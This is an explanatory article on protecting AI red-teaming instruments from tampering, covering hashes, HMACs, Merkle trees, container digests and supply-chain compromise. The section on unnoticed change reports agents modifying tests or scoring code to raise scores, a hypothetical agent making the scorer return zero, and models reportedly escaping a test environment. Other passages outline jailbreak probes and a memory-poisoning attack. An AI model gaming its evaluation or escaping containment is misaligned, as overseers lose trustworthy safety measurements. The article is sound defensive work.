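# Integrity of evaluation instruments in AI safety testing: corpus tamper checks, scanner image digests and reproducible red-team results

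## What a safety run measures with, and how it can change

Evaluators test the safety of an AI system by giving it tasks or questions to find out whether it does, or could do, harmful things. In one common form, red teaming, they act as attackers and try to get the system to do what its developer has forbidden, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings, such as which weaknesses a system has and which attacks exploit them. They say it now often produces an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that count as successful, which people use to argue that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

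The rate a safety run reports depends on the test as well as the system. If the rate falls from one month to the next, the system may have become safer, but the test may also have lost some of its prompts, or a software update may have made the judging more lenient. The result would be reported under the same name in each case. Evaluators therefore need ways to verify that the test stayed the same, and most of the available methods come from computer security.

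A safety run is one execution of a safety test, from loading the test material to the final score. Its equipment has four parts:

- the corpus: the stored prompts, tasks, reference answers and labels
- the scanner: software that sends attack prompts to an AI system automatically and flags harmful responses
- the scorer: the code or judge model that decides whether a response counts as a failure
- the harness: the software that drives the run, passes messages between the model and its environment, and writes the record

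Together they make up the instrument. The target is the AI system under test, including its model, prompts, tools and settings. The parts of the instrument are defined by function, and a single program often serves as scanner, scorer and harness.

### One run from start to finish

garak is a free scanner for large language models, the AI systems that take text and return text. The chip maker NVIDIA hosts the project. Its two central components are probes and detectors. In garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the developers define a probe as the component that tries to exploit a weakness: it determines what the prompts contain and how often to send them. A detector examines the responses for one kind of failure, such as unsafe content or a missing refusal. The developers' word for the component that connects to the target is "generator", because it generates text.

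A run begins when the user names a target on the command line. garak then selects the probes, and by default each probe has its own list of detectors. Larger corpora are stored outside the program's code. The user's machine can load them from Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The probe sends its prompts to the target, and garak stores each prompt with the target's reply in a record called an attempt.

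Next, a detector checks the reply. A simple case is the detector for DAN attacks, which are prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. The detector searches for the name DAN in brackets, which marks the character's lines. In the example from garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, a reply that has this marker and goes on to help is a hit, and a refusal without the marker is a pass. A reply that gave the forbidden help without the marker would also pass.

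The harness writes the record throughout the run. According to garak's *Reporting*, the report file holds one entry per line, and an attempt has status 0 before the program sends it, 1 when a response has arrived and 2 after evaluation. A separate hit log lists the successful attacks.

A small sample run in garak's *Reading the results* shows how much a result depends on the scorer. A profanity probe collected 20 replies from GPT-2, an early language model. One keyword detector, for profanity that refers to animals, flagged none of them. Another, for insults about mental disability, flagged three of the same 20 replies, a failure rate of 15%.

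Chouldechova and colleagues give a notation that makes the dependence explicit. A target L receives a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P; φ), where φ stands for settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. A judge J looks at the response and the prompt and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. For n prompts with one attempt each, the attack success rate is the average of the judge's answers:

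ASR = (J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)) / n

The corpus supplies the prompts and the number n, and the scorer is J. Changing either the corpus or the scorer can change the result even if L and φ stay the same.

In this invented example, an evaluator has a corpus of 400 attack prompts. The scanner sends each prompt to the target once. The scorer marks 48 responses as successful attacks, so the attack success rate is 48/400, or 12.0%.

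The words "one attempt each" matter because many scanners can send a prompt several times, and a model that refuses at first may comply on a later try. The garak developers point out that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) that works on one reply in five is a working jailbreak, yet it contributes only 20% to a rate over all replies. They therefore also report whether at least one of k attempts succeeded for each prompt, which gives the same jailbreak a score of 100% at five attempts. The invented run makes only one attempt per prompt, so both methods give 12.0%.

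### Four sources of unnoticed change

Many changes to an instrument are innocent. The standard install command for garak fetches the newest release, and newer releases score differently. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* says that scores are intentionally not stable over time, and that the same target with the same configuration will most likely get a worse overall score from a later version. It tells users to compare overall scores only within one version and configuration. The program also prints a checksum, a short code for comparing runs, and two runs with different checksums are definitely not comparable. Garak's *Calibration* explains that relative scores compare the target with a set of recent models, so a target's relative score can change when the developers refresh that set, even if its own pass rate has not changed.

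Configuration errors have the same effect without any update. Garak's command-line options include the threshold above which a response counts as a hit, the number of replies per prompt, the detectors and the random seed. Suppose that in the invented run somebody raises the threshold by mistake and only 36 of the 48 successful attacks still count as hits. The rate falls to 9.0% without an error message.

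A person with a stake in the result can do this on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, gives the absence of conflicts of interest as one reason for having third parties test AI systems. A product team close to launch has an obvious conflict. If a member of that team deleted 20 of the 48 prompts that had worked, a repeat run with the same responses to the remaining prompts would give 28 successes in 380 attempts, or 7.4%. A company that sells safeguards may instead want its customers to see a high rate.

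Evaluators seldom write all of their instrument themselves; they download scanners, libraries and corpora from public sites. An attacker who took over the account that publishes a scanner could release a version whose detector ignores successful attacks in one language, and evaluators who updated that day would install it along with the ordinary fixes. Sites that host corpora are also vulnerable. OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform, according to reports cited by PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such a break-in can give an intruder access to stored corpora, though it does not by itself show that anyone altered one.

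Finally, the target can change the instrument. An agent, meaning a model that can run code and use other tools, may be able to access the files used to score it. NIST, the US standards agency, cites cases in which the evaluation organisation METR observed models modifying tests or scoring code to get a higher score. In the invented run, an agent that made the scorer always return 0 would reduce the rate to 0.0%.

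### Hashes, keys, signatures and containers

A hash, or digest, is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and in practice any change, even of one character, gives a different one. SHA-256 is a widely used method whose output is usually written as 64 characters. The download page for garak lists a SHA-256 hash for the source archive of version 0.15.0 that starts with f85315c1 and ends with acf5e07b. Anyone who downloads the archive can compute its hash and compare it with the listed one.

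Checking a corpus for tampering requires a reference hash that the attacker could not also change. An evaluator who saved the hash of a 400-prompt corpus somewhere safe in March will get a different hash in June if 20 prompts have been deleted. If the saved hash is in the same folder as the corpus, whoever deletes the prompts can compute a new hash for the remaining 380 and overwrite the old one.

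A secret key, which is a long random value that only certain people or machines hold, closes that gap. An HMAC is a hash-based code computed with such a key, and only key holders can produce or check it. The product team member without the key can still delete prompts, but cannot make a matching code for the prompts that remain.

Outsiders should be able to check the corpus without a key that would also let them forge the code. Digital signatures make this possible: the signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these data. It doesn't protect against a dishonest signer or a thief who has copied the key. An attacker who has taken over a supplier's account may be able to publish a harmful release with a correct hash and, if the signing key was also within reach, a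 valid signature.

A scanner's behaviour also depends on the software around it. A container image packages a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so that it runs in much the same way on different machines. A container is a running copy of an image. *BLACKICE*, by Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, describes an image for red teaming built at the software company Databricks. The image holds 14 open-source tools, including garak. Many of these tools need conflicting versions of the same libraries, so most of the command-line tools run in separate environments. The build file fixes each tool's version by release number or by the hash that identifies a particular state of its source code.

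The image also lets users modify a tool's source code by putting changes in a designated folder, and the build process applies them before installation. Kaplan and colleagues added this so that users could, for example, connect a tool to a model it does not support. As a result, two teams can truthfully report the same tool at the same version while running different code. An image digest, the hash that identifies the exact contents of an image, would tell their images apart. It would not cover a target that runs on another company's servers, because that target is outside the image.

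### Integrity and validity

These devices serve different purposes, which the following terms distinguish. Integrity means that the data has not changed, for example that the 400 prompts in June are the same as those in March. Authenticity concerns who vouches for the data, for instance whether the corpus really comes from the institute named on it. Confidentiality concerns who can see the data. A corpus on a public website can have perfect integrity but no confidentiality, and encrypting a corpus does not show who wrote it.

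Confidentiality matters in testing because a model may do better on questions it was trained on. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. The network's ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The AI Security Institute wants developers to be able to guarantee that they do not log its test prompts.

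Integrity controls do not ensure validity, which is whether the test measures the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues make the point with a deliberately absurd definition of bad behaviour, under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". An evaluator could hash the code that applies this precise definition, sign it and run it in a fixed container for years, but the results would be worthless as evidence about safety.

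Realistic failures are less obvious. In the same paper's terms, the judge J stands in for an ideal judgement s, which would correctly settle whether each response is harmful and is what evaluators care about. The developers of garak measure the distance between the two with precision, the share of flagged responses that are real hits, and recall, the share of real hits that the detector flags. Suppose the scorer in the invented run has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Of its 48 flagged responses, 36 are real successes. Those 36 are 60% of all real successes, so there were 60 among the 400 responses. The true rate is therefore 15.0%, and the reported rate of 12.0% is three points too low even if every hash in the run matches. Such a detector counts as "good" on garak's own scale because its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67, and the "good" band goes from 0.6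 to 0.8.

Even with a perfect scorer, the choice of prompts would be open to dispute. If all 400 prompts are in English and the product's users write in twelve languages, the rate may be a poor guide to the attacks the product will face. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as a question of external validity, meaning whether test results carry over to real conditions. Its guidance calls for the same scoring criteria and graders whenever evaluators compare outputs, but it covers automated capability tests and excludes red teaming. Even for automated tests, consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026.

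Validity depends on integrity in one respect. When evaluators test whether a scorer works, they test a particular version of it. The AI Security Institute, for example, uses scores from human experts to calibrate the language models that grade its tests. If somebody later replaces the grading model or rewrites its instructions, the calibration applies to a scorer no longer in use, and without a record of the change nobody will know to recalibrate.

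## Checking that the test corpus is unchanged

To check a corpus, an evaluator compares its items with hashes that somebody recorded on approving it. An item is one prompt or task with its reference answer and label. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write each item in canonical form, meaning one agreed way of writing the same data.
2. Compute a hash of each item, usually with SHA-256.
3. List the hashes beside the items' identifiers, and add the number of items and the corpus version.
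4. Authenticate the list with an HMAC or a digital signature.
5. Before the run, verify the HMAC or signature, recompute every item's hash and compare it with the list.
6. After the run, make the same comparison again.

If there is a mismatch in step 5, the harness should stop before it sends any prompt to the target. A mismatch in step 6 means the corpus changed after the first check, so the evaluator cannot use the result without finding out which prompts the target received.

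The HMAC or signature in step 4 has to cover the whole list. If each item had only its own HMAC, someone could delete 20 of 400 items and the remaining 380 would still pass. Model files have the same problem. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on tampering with the memory components of language models, includes a verifier that checks a signed list of file hashes before loading a model. It rejects missing, additional and modified files.

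### Ten reworded prompts

In the invented run, 48 of 400 prompts (12.0%) succeeded. Suppose a member of the product team rewords 10 of those 48 so that they no longer work, for example by removing the story that disguised the request. If the target responds to the other 390 prompts as before, 38 attacks succeed and the rate falls to 9.5%. The corpus still has 400 prompts with the same identifiers and topics, so counting them would not detect the edits. A reader who sees only the two rates might attribute the difference to chance.

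If someone edits 10 prompts in the corpus, a single hash of the whole file will no longer match, but it will not show which prompts changed. With one hash per prompt, the comparison fails for those 10 identifiers, and the harness can print them. The evaluator also needs a backup copy to see the old wording, because nobody can recover a prompt from its hash.

Rewording attacks can change a test result substantially. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured this on a small test server that refused any request matching one of eight text patterns typical of known attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, reworded the attacks under instructions to keep their intent and avoid the original trigger words. The share of attacks the server blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. The rewording in that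 experiment made the attacks stronger, whereas the product team member in the example wants to make them weaker.

### Canonical form

A hash depends on the bytes of a file, and two files can have different bytes but the same text. Windows programs traditionally end a line with two characters, a carriage return and a line feed, while Linux and macOS use only the line feed. If a colleague opens the corpus on Windows and saves it without changing a word, every line may gain a byte, which changes the file's hash.

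Key order can also cause false alarms. Many corpora use JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, or keys. The order of the fields has no meaning in JSON, so `{"id": "p017", "label": "harmful"}` and `{"label": "harmful", "id": "p017"}` are the same item, but their hashes differ. A program that reads the corpus and writes it out again can swap the fields. These false alarms do not corrupt a result, but staff who see one every week will learn to ignore the check.

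*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules that remove these differences. A program following the scheme drops the spaces and line breaks between the parts of an item and sorts the keys, including those of nested objects. It writes numbers in one fixed form, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. It then encodes the text as UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes. Both versions of item p017 then produce the same bytes and therefore the same hash.

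The scheme preserves the order of lists, which suits attacks with several messages because the order of the messages is part of the attack. It also preserves the text inside quotation marks, so changing a line ending inside a prompt to the Windows form changes the hash, as does replacing an é with an e followed by a separate accent character. These are real differences because the target would receive different characters. An evaluator who prefers to treat them as equal must convert the prompts before hashing them and send the converted prompts to the target.

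Canonical form can also remove a difference. The scheme stores numbers with limited precision, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333, and two long numbers that differ only in their last digits can become identical. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. They also forbid two fields with the same name in one object. Without that rule, an item could have two "prompt" fields, and the program that computes the hash might read one while the scanner sends the other.

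### How an HMAC works

*Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) sets out the two properties of the hash function that the check relies on. Second-preimage resistance means nobody can feasibly find another input with the same hash as a given one. Collision resistance means nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same hash. To edit an existing prompt undetected, a person would have to defeat second-preimage resistance. A person who contributes a new prompt has an easier task, because they can prepare a harmless version and a useful one with the same hash, then swap them later, so any collision is enough. Researchers demonstrated a practical collision for SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2017. NIST rates the collision strength of SHA-256 at 128 bits, which means an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ computations to find a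 collision.

The product team member does not need to break SHA-256 if they can simply overwrite the list of hashes. An HMAC on the list prevents that. Its formula is:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K′ xor opad) || H((K′ xor ipad) || m))

The parts of the formula are as follows:

- m is the message, in this case the list of item hashes in canonical form.
- H is the hash function, for example SHA-256.
- K is the secret key. K′ is the same key brought to the length of the blocks in which H processes data, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. A shorter key gets zeros at the end; the program first hashes a longer key and then adds the zeros.
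- ipad ("inner pad") is the byte 00110110 repeated to fill the block, and opad ("outer pad") is the byte 01011100 repeated in the same way. Both are public constants.
- xor compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.
- || joins two strings end to end.

The program first combines the key with ipad, appends the list and hashes the result. It then combines the key with opad, appends the first hash and hashes the result again. With SHA-256, the final code is 32 bytes, whatever the size of the corpus.

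Without the outer hash, the code would be H(K || m), the hash of the key followed by the list, and an attacker could forge one without knowing the key. SHA-256 processes its input block by block and outputs its internal state after the last block. An attacker who has the code for one list could continue from that state and compute a valid code for the same list with extra entries at the end. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, note that the outer hash rules out such length-extension attacks.

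Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti published the formula as an internet specification in *HMAC* (1997), and the US government later adopted it as the standard FIPS 198-1. According to NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC*, the agency proposed in June 2025 to withdraw that standard and move the specification to a new publication. Sönmez Turan and Brandão wrote the first draft, which has the same formula as the 1997 text.

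The draft allows users to shorten the code. With a 64-bit code, an attacker who can try 2²⁴ codes (about 17 million) has a one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) chance of finding a valid one. Since a single code covers the whole corpus, an evaluator gains almost nothing by shortening it.

### Who can forge and who can verify

| Method | Who can make a valid code for an altered corpus | Who can verify the code | What the evaluator must protect |
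|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone, but to pass the check they must also replace the reference hash | Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the reference hash | The reference hash, against replacement |
| HMAC | Anyone with the secret key | Only holders of the secret key | The secret key |
| Digital signature | Anyone with the private key | Anyone with the public key | The private key, and the public key against replacement |

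A plain hash is enough to detect changes if the people who can edit the corpus cannot change the reference hash. An evaluator can arrange that by publishing the hash in a report or giving it to another organisation. An HMAC suits a single team that trusts everyone who holds the key.

If an evaluator and a developer share a key and later disagree about which prompts the test contained, neither can prove their version with an HMAC, because either could have computed it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão write that, unlike a digital signature, an HMAC gives assurance that is not transferable to third parties. A regulator or customer who wants to verify the corpus therefore needs a signature.

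Sönmez Turan and Brandão require an HMAC key to have at least 128 bits, to stay secret and to serve no other purpose. Krawczyk and colleagues add that users should choose keys at random and replace them from time to time, which limits the damage if one leaks. Before computing the code with a new key, an evaluator should verify the corpus with the old one, because otherwise the new code might authenticate an already altered corpus.

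The person who approves the corpus can hold the key, but nobody with an interest in the result should. This is hard to arrange with an HMAC because the computer that verifies the corpus also needs the key, so anyone who controls that computer can forge a code. With a signature, the computer needs only the public key, and the approver can keep the private key elsewhere. The evaluator must still prevent anyone from replacing the public key or removing the check from the harness.

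Software that authenticates data automatically can undermine careful custody of the key. *SMSR* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that stores information between conversations and protects it with HMACs. A legitimate user feeds the agent false company policies through ordinary conversation, and the false entries receive valid HMACs. A corpus tool that computed a new HMAC whenever somebody saved the file would also authenticate the ten reworded prompts. The approver should therefore compare the old and new versions before using the key.

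### The gap between the check and the run

A corpus can change after it passes the check. Suppose the harness verifies the file at 9:00 and then reads prompts from the disk one at a time for two hours. Someone who replaces the file at 9:05 can alter almost the whole run. The check after the run will detect the replacement if it is still there, but a careful attacker would restore the original file before the run ends.

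*BadEngram* states the same limit for its verifier of model files. The paper says the method does not detect changes made after verification, harmful files that the legitimate signer has signed, or a break-in at the systems that build or sign the files. In the paper's test, the verifier accepted an unmodified model, rejected a tampered one, and flagged exactly the six parameter blocks that the attack had changed.

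An evaluator can close most of the gap between checking the corpus and using it by having the harness read the corpus into memory once, hash that copy and take every prompt from it. The harness could instead check each prompt's hash just before sending the prompt, which would leave an attacker very little time to change it. Neither method helps if the attacker can alter the harness while it is running. The evaluator can also compare the prompts in the run's record with the corpus afterwards, provided the record contains the text the harness actually sent.

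### Guessable prompts

Publishing the hashes lets outsiders verify later that an evaluator used a particular corpus. For a secret corpus this is risky, because anyone who guesses an item can confirm the guess by hashing it and looking for the hash in the list. Guessing a long, original prompt is infeasible, but many attack prompts are close copies of well-known jailbreaks, and some items have very few possible values. If the corpus stores a four-option question with the letter of its correct answer, an outsider who knows the question can find the answer by hashing the question with each of the four letters.

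A random value called a salt prevents this. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), the owner of the data draws a separate 32-byte salt s for each item and publishes a commitment:

c = SHA-256(tag || s || h)

Here h is the item's hash and tag is a label. Someone who guesses the item correctly still cannot confirm the guess without the salt s. To open one commitment, the owner discloses s and h, and anyone can recompute c. The owner cannot substitute another item at that point, because that would require finding another salt and hash that give the same c. Each item needs its own salt, because opening one commitment would reveal a shared salt and expose the rest of the corpus to guessing.

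An HMAC also prevents outsiders from confirming a guess, because they do not have the key. But without the key they cannot verify a disclosed item either, and if the owner gives them the key, they can forge codes.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets an evaluator show that one prompt belonged to the corpus without sending the other 399 or a list of all their hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs that use such trees to record the certificates that identify websites.

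The program hashes each item to form the leaves of the tree. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Laurie and colleagues put the byte 00 in front of an item and the byte 01 in front of a pair before hashing. Without these prefixes, an attacker could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as if they were an item.

The root hash changes if anybody alters, deletes or reorders an item. For 400 items, the program computes 399 hashes above the leaves. The evaluator has to authenticate only the root, which is 32 bytes long with SHA-256, whereas the list of all 400 leaf hashes takes up 12,800 bytes.

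To prove that a prompt was in the corpus, the evaluator supplies the prompt and the hashes it is combined with on the way up the tree. The verifier hashes the prompt, joins the result with the first supplied hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final value equals the authenticated root, the prompt was in the corpus. *PrivaDE* (2025), which describes a system for evaluating data before a sale, gives the number of hashes in such a proof as log₂ n, rounded up, for n items. With 32-byte hashes, a proof has 9 hashes (288 bytes) for a corpus of 400 prompts and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a corpus of a million.

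Some proofs in a tree of 400 items are shorter than others. The method of Laurie and colleagues splits the corpus at the largest power of two below its size, so the root joins a group of 256 items to a group of 144. The group of 144 splits again into 128 and 16. The last 16 items are nearer the root, so their proofs need only 6 hashes, while proofs for the other 384 need 9.

The Merkle root alone would not show which ten prompts had been reworded, so an evaluator should also keep the full list of item hashes. Secret corpora still need salts, because a proof for one item usually contains its neighbour's hash, which the recipient could use to test guesses about the neighbour.

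### Revisions and attacks written during the run

Evaluators may have good reasons to change a corpus, such as correcting a wrong label or adding a new kind of attack. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) sets rules that keep these changes visible. Each stored attack, called a probe, has a fixed identifier. If the probe's text changes, the new version gets an identifier with a different ending, such as 002 instead of 001, and the old identifier stays on record. An update from corpus version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 may add probes but must keep all existing identifiers. Only a new major version, such as 2.0.0, may retire or reuse an identifier.

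Suppose the ten rewordings in the invented corpus were honest improvements. Under these rules, the ten prompts would have new identifiers, and a reader could compare the two runs on the 390 prompts they share. The earlier run had 48 successes, 10 of them on prompts that later changed, so both runs had 38 successes on the shared prompts, or 9.7%. The fall in the overall rate from 12.0% to 9.5% therefore came entirely from the rewording.

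A Merkle tree can be used to prove that a revision only added items at the end of the corpus. Laurie and colleagues describe a consistency proof, which shows that all the items of an earlier tree appear, unchanged and in the same order, at the start of a later one. The proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, where n is the number of items in the later tree. For a corpus that grows from 400 to 450 items, that is at most 10 hashes, or 320 bytes.

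Some scanners use a language model to write new attacks based on the target's responses, so the evaluator cannot hash these attacks in advance. The evaluator can hash the starting prompts and the attacking model's instructions before the run, then save every generated attack and hash the collection afterwards. The later hash can reveal changes made after the run, but it does not show that the attacking model worked properly. Another team can send the saved attacks to a different target and know that the prompts are the same. This would not fully repeat the original test, because the attacking model would have written different prompts in response to the new target.

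Attacks that do not depend on the target's replies can be prepared before the test begins. In the rewording experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five versions of each of 60 attacks. Maiorano added all 300 to the project's version history before measuring how many the server blocked, so that the results could not influence the choice of prompts.

### Hashes in two published benchmarks

Maiorano calls a corpus "locked" if its probes have permanent identifiers, its author has recorded a hash of the file at a fixed date, and any changed probe gets a new identifier. The corpus in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* has 17 probes in five categories from a list of risks for language model applications by OWASP, a community organisation for software security. Each entry also records the expected outcome at each level of defence. Maiorano committed the corpus and its SHA-256 hash to the project's version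 history before the first test run, so that anyone could see a later attempt to adjust the probes to the results. Anyone reproducing the companion paper's work starts by verifying this hash.

The locked file determines only part of what the program sends. The program tries each probe at several addresses on the target and may add follow-up requests. Against a server without defences, the 17 probes produced 40 findings. Another program could send different requests using the same verified corpus and produce a different number of findings.

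*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compares tools that search program code for security flaws. It tests them on 26 deliberately vulnerable applications with 796 hand-labelled entries, including 120 traps that look like flaws but are safe. The benchmark's manifest contains a hash of the label folder, the identifier of each application's exact code version, and a hash of the standard prompt for language models. Changing a label changes the folder hash, but the hash doesn't identify which entry changed.

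Both benchmarks use hashes without a secret key. This is sensible for public material, since outsiders could not verify an HMAC, but it gives little protection against the publisher, who can change the files and the hashes together. Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, whose product came first on the benchmark's main measure. They disclose this conflict of interest and have released the labels, the tools' outputs and the scoring code. Nothing suggests that they altered a label to help their product, but outsiders would need an earlier copy or the public version history to detect a changed label. A digital signature would not help, since the company could sign the altered version too.

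HMACs are used elsewhere in AI security. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a program that checks an HMAC on every record in an agent's memory and discards records without a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a chain of HMACs to protect a log. There seems to be no published account of a safety test that protects its corpus with an HMAC, although organisations with private corpora may use one without saying so.

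According to *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an attacker can avoid the memory check by placing false instructions in a tool's output, which carries no HMAC. Similarly, a corpus check would not detect changes to any prompts that reach the target from outside the corpus file during a safety run, for instance from the scanner's own code.

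## Identifying the scanner by its image digest

If the scanner runs in a container, evaluators can identify its code by the image digest. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry group, publishes the specification for container images, which defines the parts of an image and how to compute the digest.

### Layers, configuration and manifest

A layer is an archive of files. The first layer usually holds the basic files of an operating system, and later layers add libraries and the scanner. Software on the evaluator's machine unpacks the layers in order, so a file in a later layer replaces an earlier file of the same name. The configuration is a text file that lists the layers in order and gives default settings, such as the command that starts the scanner.

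The image manifest is a short JSON file that lists the type, size in bytes and digest of the configuration and of each layer. In OCI's example, the configuration is 7,023 bytes and the three layers are 32,654, 16,724 and 73,109 bytes.

OCI defines a digest as:

D = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(C))

C is the content as a string of bytes, and hex converts the hash to 64 characters. For the image digest, C is the manifest. OCI recommends checking the content's size before computing its digest, which reduces the number of inputs an attacker can search for a collision.

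The manifest contains the digests of all the other parts, so the image digest covers them too, as the root of a Merkle tree covers the items below it. If somebody changes one character in a detector, the digest of the layer containing it changes. The manifest must then list the new digest, which changes the manifest's own digest.

Some harmless changes also give an image a new digest. Adding an annotation (a free-text note) to the manifest does this even though every program file is the same, and so does compressing the same layer with different settings. The configuration lists hashes of the uncompressed layers, so recompression doesn't change the configuration's own hash, which OCI calls the image ID. An evaluator who compares one team's image ID with another team's image digest will always find a mismatch, so a record should state which of the two it contains.

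### Tags and digests

Most people refer to an image by a tag, a readable label such as "1.4" or "latest". A registry, a server that stores images, looks up the tag and returns the manifest it currently points to. ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* warns that the same tag can point to different digests over time. Anyone with permission to publish to the image's repository can move the tag.

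Publishers often move tags for good reasons. If a library in the base layer has a security flaw, they may rebuild version 1.4 with a corrected library and keep the tag. Someone who pulls (downloads) the image before and after the rebuild then has two different images, both tagged 1.4. The manual for Docker, the most widely used container software, presents this as a convenience, because pulling a tag again gives the user the most recent version. For users who want a fixed version, the manual describes pulling by digest.

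A digest always refers to the same image contents, because different contents have a different digest. The publisher can still delete the image, however, and then nobody can download it using the digest. Evaluators who expect to repeat a run should therefore keep a copy in their own registry.

### One tag, several processors

Programs for Intel and AMD processors do not run directly on ARM processors, so publishers often build an image once for each type. The tag then points to an image index, a file that lists a separate manifest for each platform. OCI's example index lists one manifest for IBM's Power processors and another for Intel and AMD processors. When a user pulls the tag, the container software picks the manifest that suits the machine.

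The single tag in that example therefore has at least three digests associated with it, one for the index and one for each manifest. A team with an Intel server and a team with an ARM laptop can pull the same tag at the same moment and run images with different digests. Evaluators should record both the index digest, which the two teams share, and the platform manifest's digest, which identifies the programs that ran. If they can record only one, the platform manifest's digest is the better choice.

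### From tag to log entry

An evaluator can fix the scanner for a series of runs as follows:

1. Resolve the tag once, when approving the scanner. Docker's command `docker buildx imagetools inspect <image-name>:<tag>` shows the digest.
2. Record the index digest, the platform manifest digest, the tag and the date, and store the record where the scanner's users cannot change it.
3. Pull the image by digest on every machine, with `docker pull <image-name>@sha256:<digest>`.
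4. Verify the download. Container software normally does this itself, and an evaluator can repeat the check by computing the SHA-256 hash of the manifest exactly as the registry delivered it.
5. Start the container by digest, and write the digest of the container that actually ran into the log.

If twenty machines each resolved the "latest" tag separately overnight, some could run the old scanner and others the new one, and the final rate would combine results from both.

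The log entry in step 5 should come from the container software on the host machine. A setup script only shows which image someone intended to run, and the scanner cannot report its own digest from inside the image, because writing the digest there would change the digest. OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises the names of log fields, has a field for the digest, `oci.manifest.digest`, still marked as in development. A dishonest operator could enter a false value, so proving to outsiders what a machine loaded requires hardware attestation, a statement signed by the processor.

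### Components outside the image

A scanner with the right digest can still behave differently from one run to the next, because its behaviour depends partly on things outside the image.

| Component | How it can change | How to pin it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector models and probe lists that the scanner downloads at start | The publisher uploads a new version | Download one specific revision in advance, hash the files, and block the scanner's access to download sites |
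| Mounted files, meaning host files that the container can use | Anyone with access to the host edits them | Hash them before the run and mount them as read-only |
| Environment variables | A machine or a user supplies a different value | Set them all from one saved file and hash that file, leaving out secret access keys |
| Command-line settings | Somebody types a different option | Save the full command and any settings file, and log the values in effect after the program has filled in its defaults |
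| Remote judge models | The provider updates the model | Request a dated version if there is one, log the version named in each reply, and rescore a fixed set of responses |

The image digest covers the default threshold in the image, but a user can override that default on the command line. A user who typed in the mistaken threshold that lowered the invented run's rate from 12.0% to 9.0% would not have changed the digest.

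Mounted files can also replace parts of the scanner. If a user mounts a host folder over the image's detector folder, the container uses the detectors from the host instead of those in the image. The digest stays the same because the image has not changed. An evaluator should therefore log where every folder is mounted and the hashes of its files.

A judge model on another company's servers is the hardest component to pin. The evaluator cannot hash its files and has to rely on the provider to keep the model behind a version name unchanged. Rescoring old responses gives some independent evidence. Suppose the evaluator resubmits 100 responses before each run and compares the verdicts with the judge's earlier ones. If an updated judge disagrees with the old one on 1% of responses, it will still agree on all 100 with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 responses, the probability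 falls to about 5%. Some disagreement can also come from randomness in the judge, so the evaluator needs to know how often an unchanged judge gives different verdicts on the same response. Running a downloadable judge model on the evaluator's own machines avoids the problem, because the evaluator can then hash the model's files.

The image also doesn't include the host's hardware and kernel, or the target, so the target needs its own hashes.

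### The Trivy compromise of March 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. It doesn't test AI models, but evaluators download the scanners that do through the same channels. *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the maintainers' advisory on GitHub, reports that an attacker used stolen credentials on 19 March 2026 to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. It was available for about three hours.

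The attacker also altered two add-ons that run Trivy automatically on GitHub, a site where developers store and build code. Version tags on GitHub point to commits, which are saved states of the source code, and each commit has a hash that identifies it, just as a digest identifies an image. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of the add-on trivy-action, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, to malicious commits. On 22 March, the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious images on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, under the tags 0.69.5 and 0.69.6.

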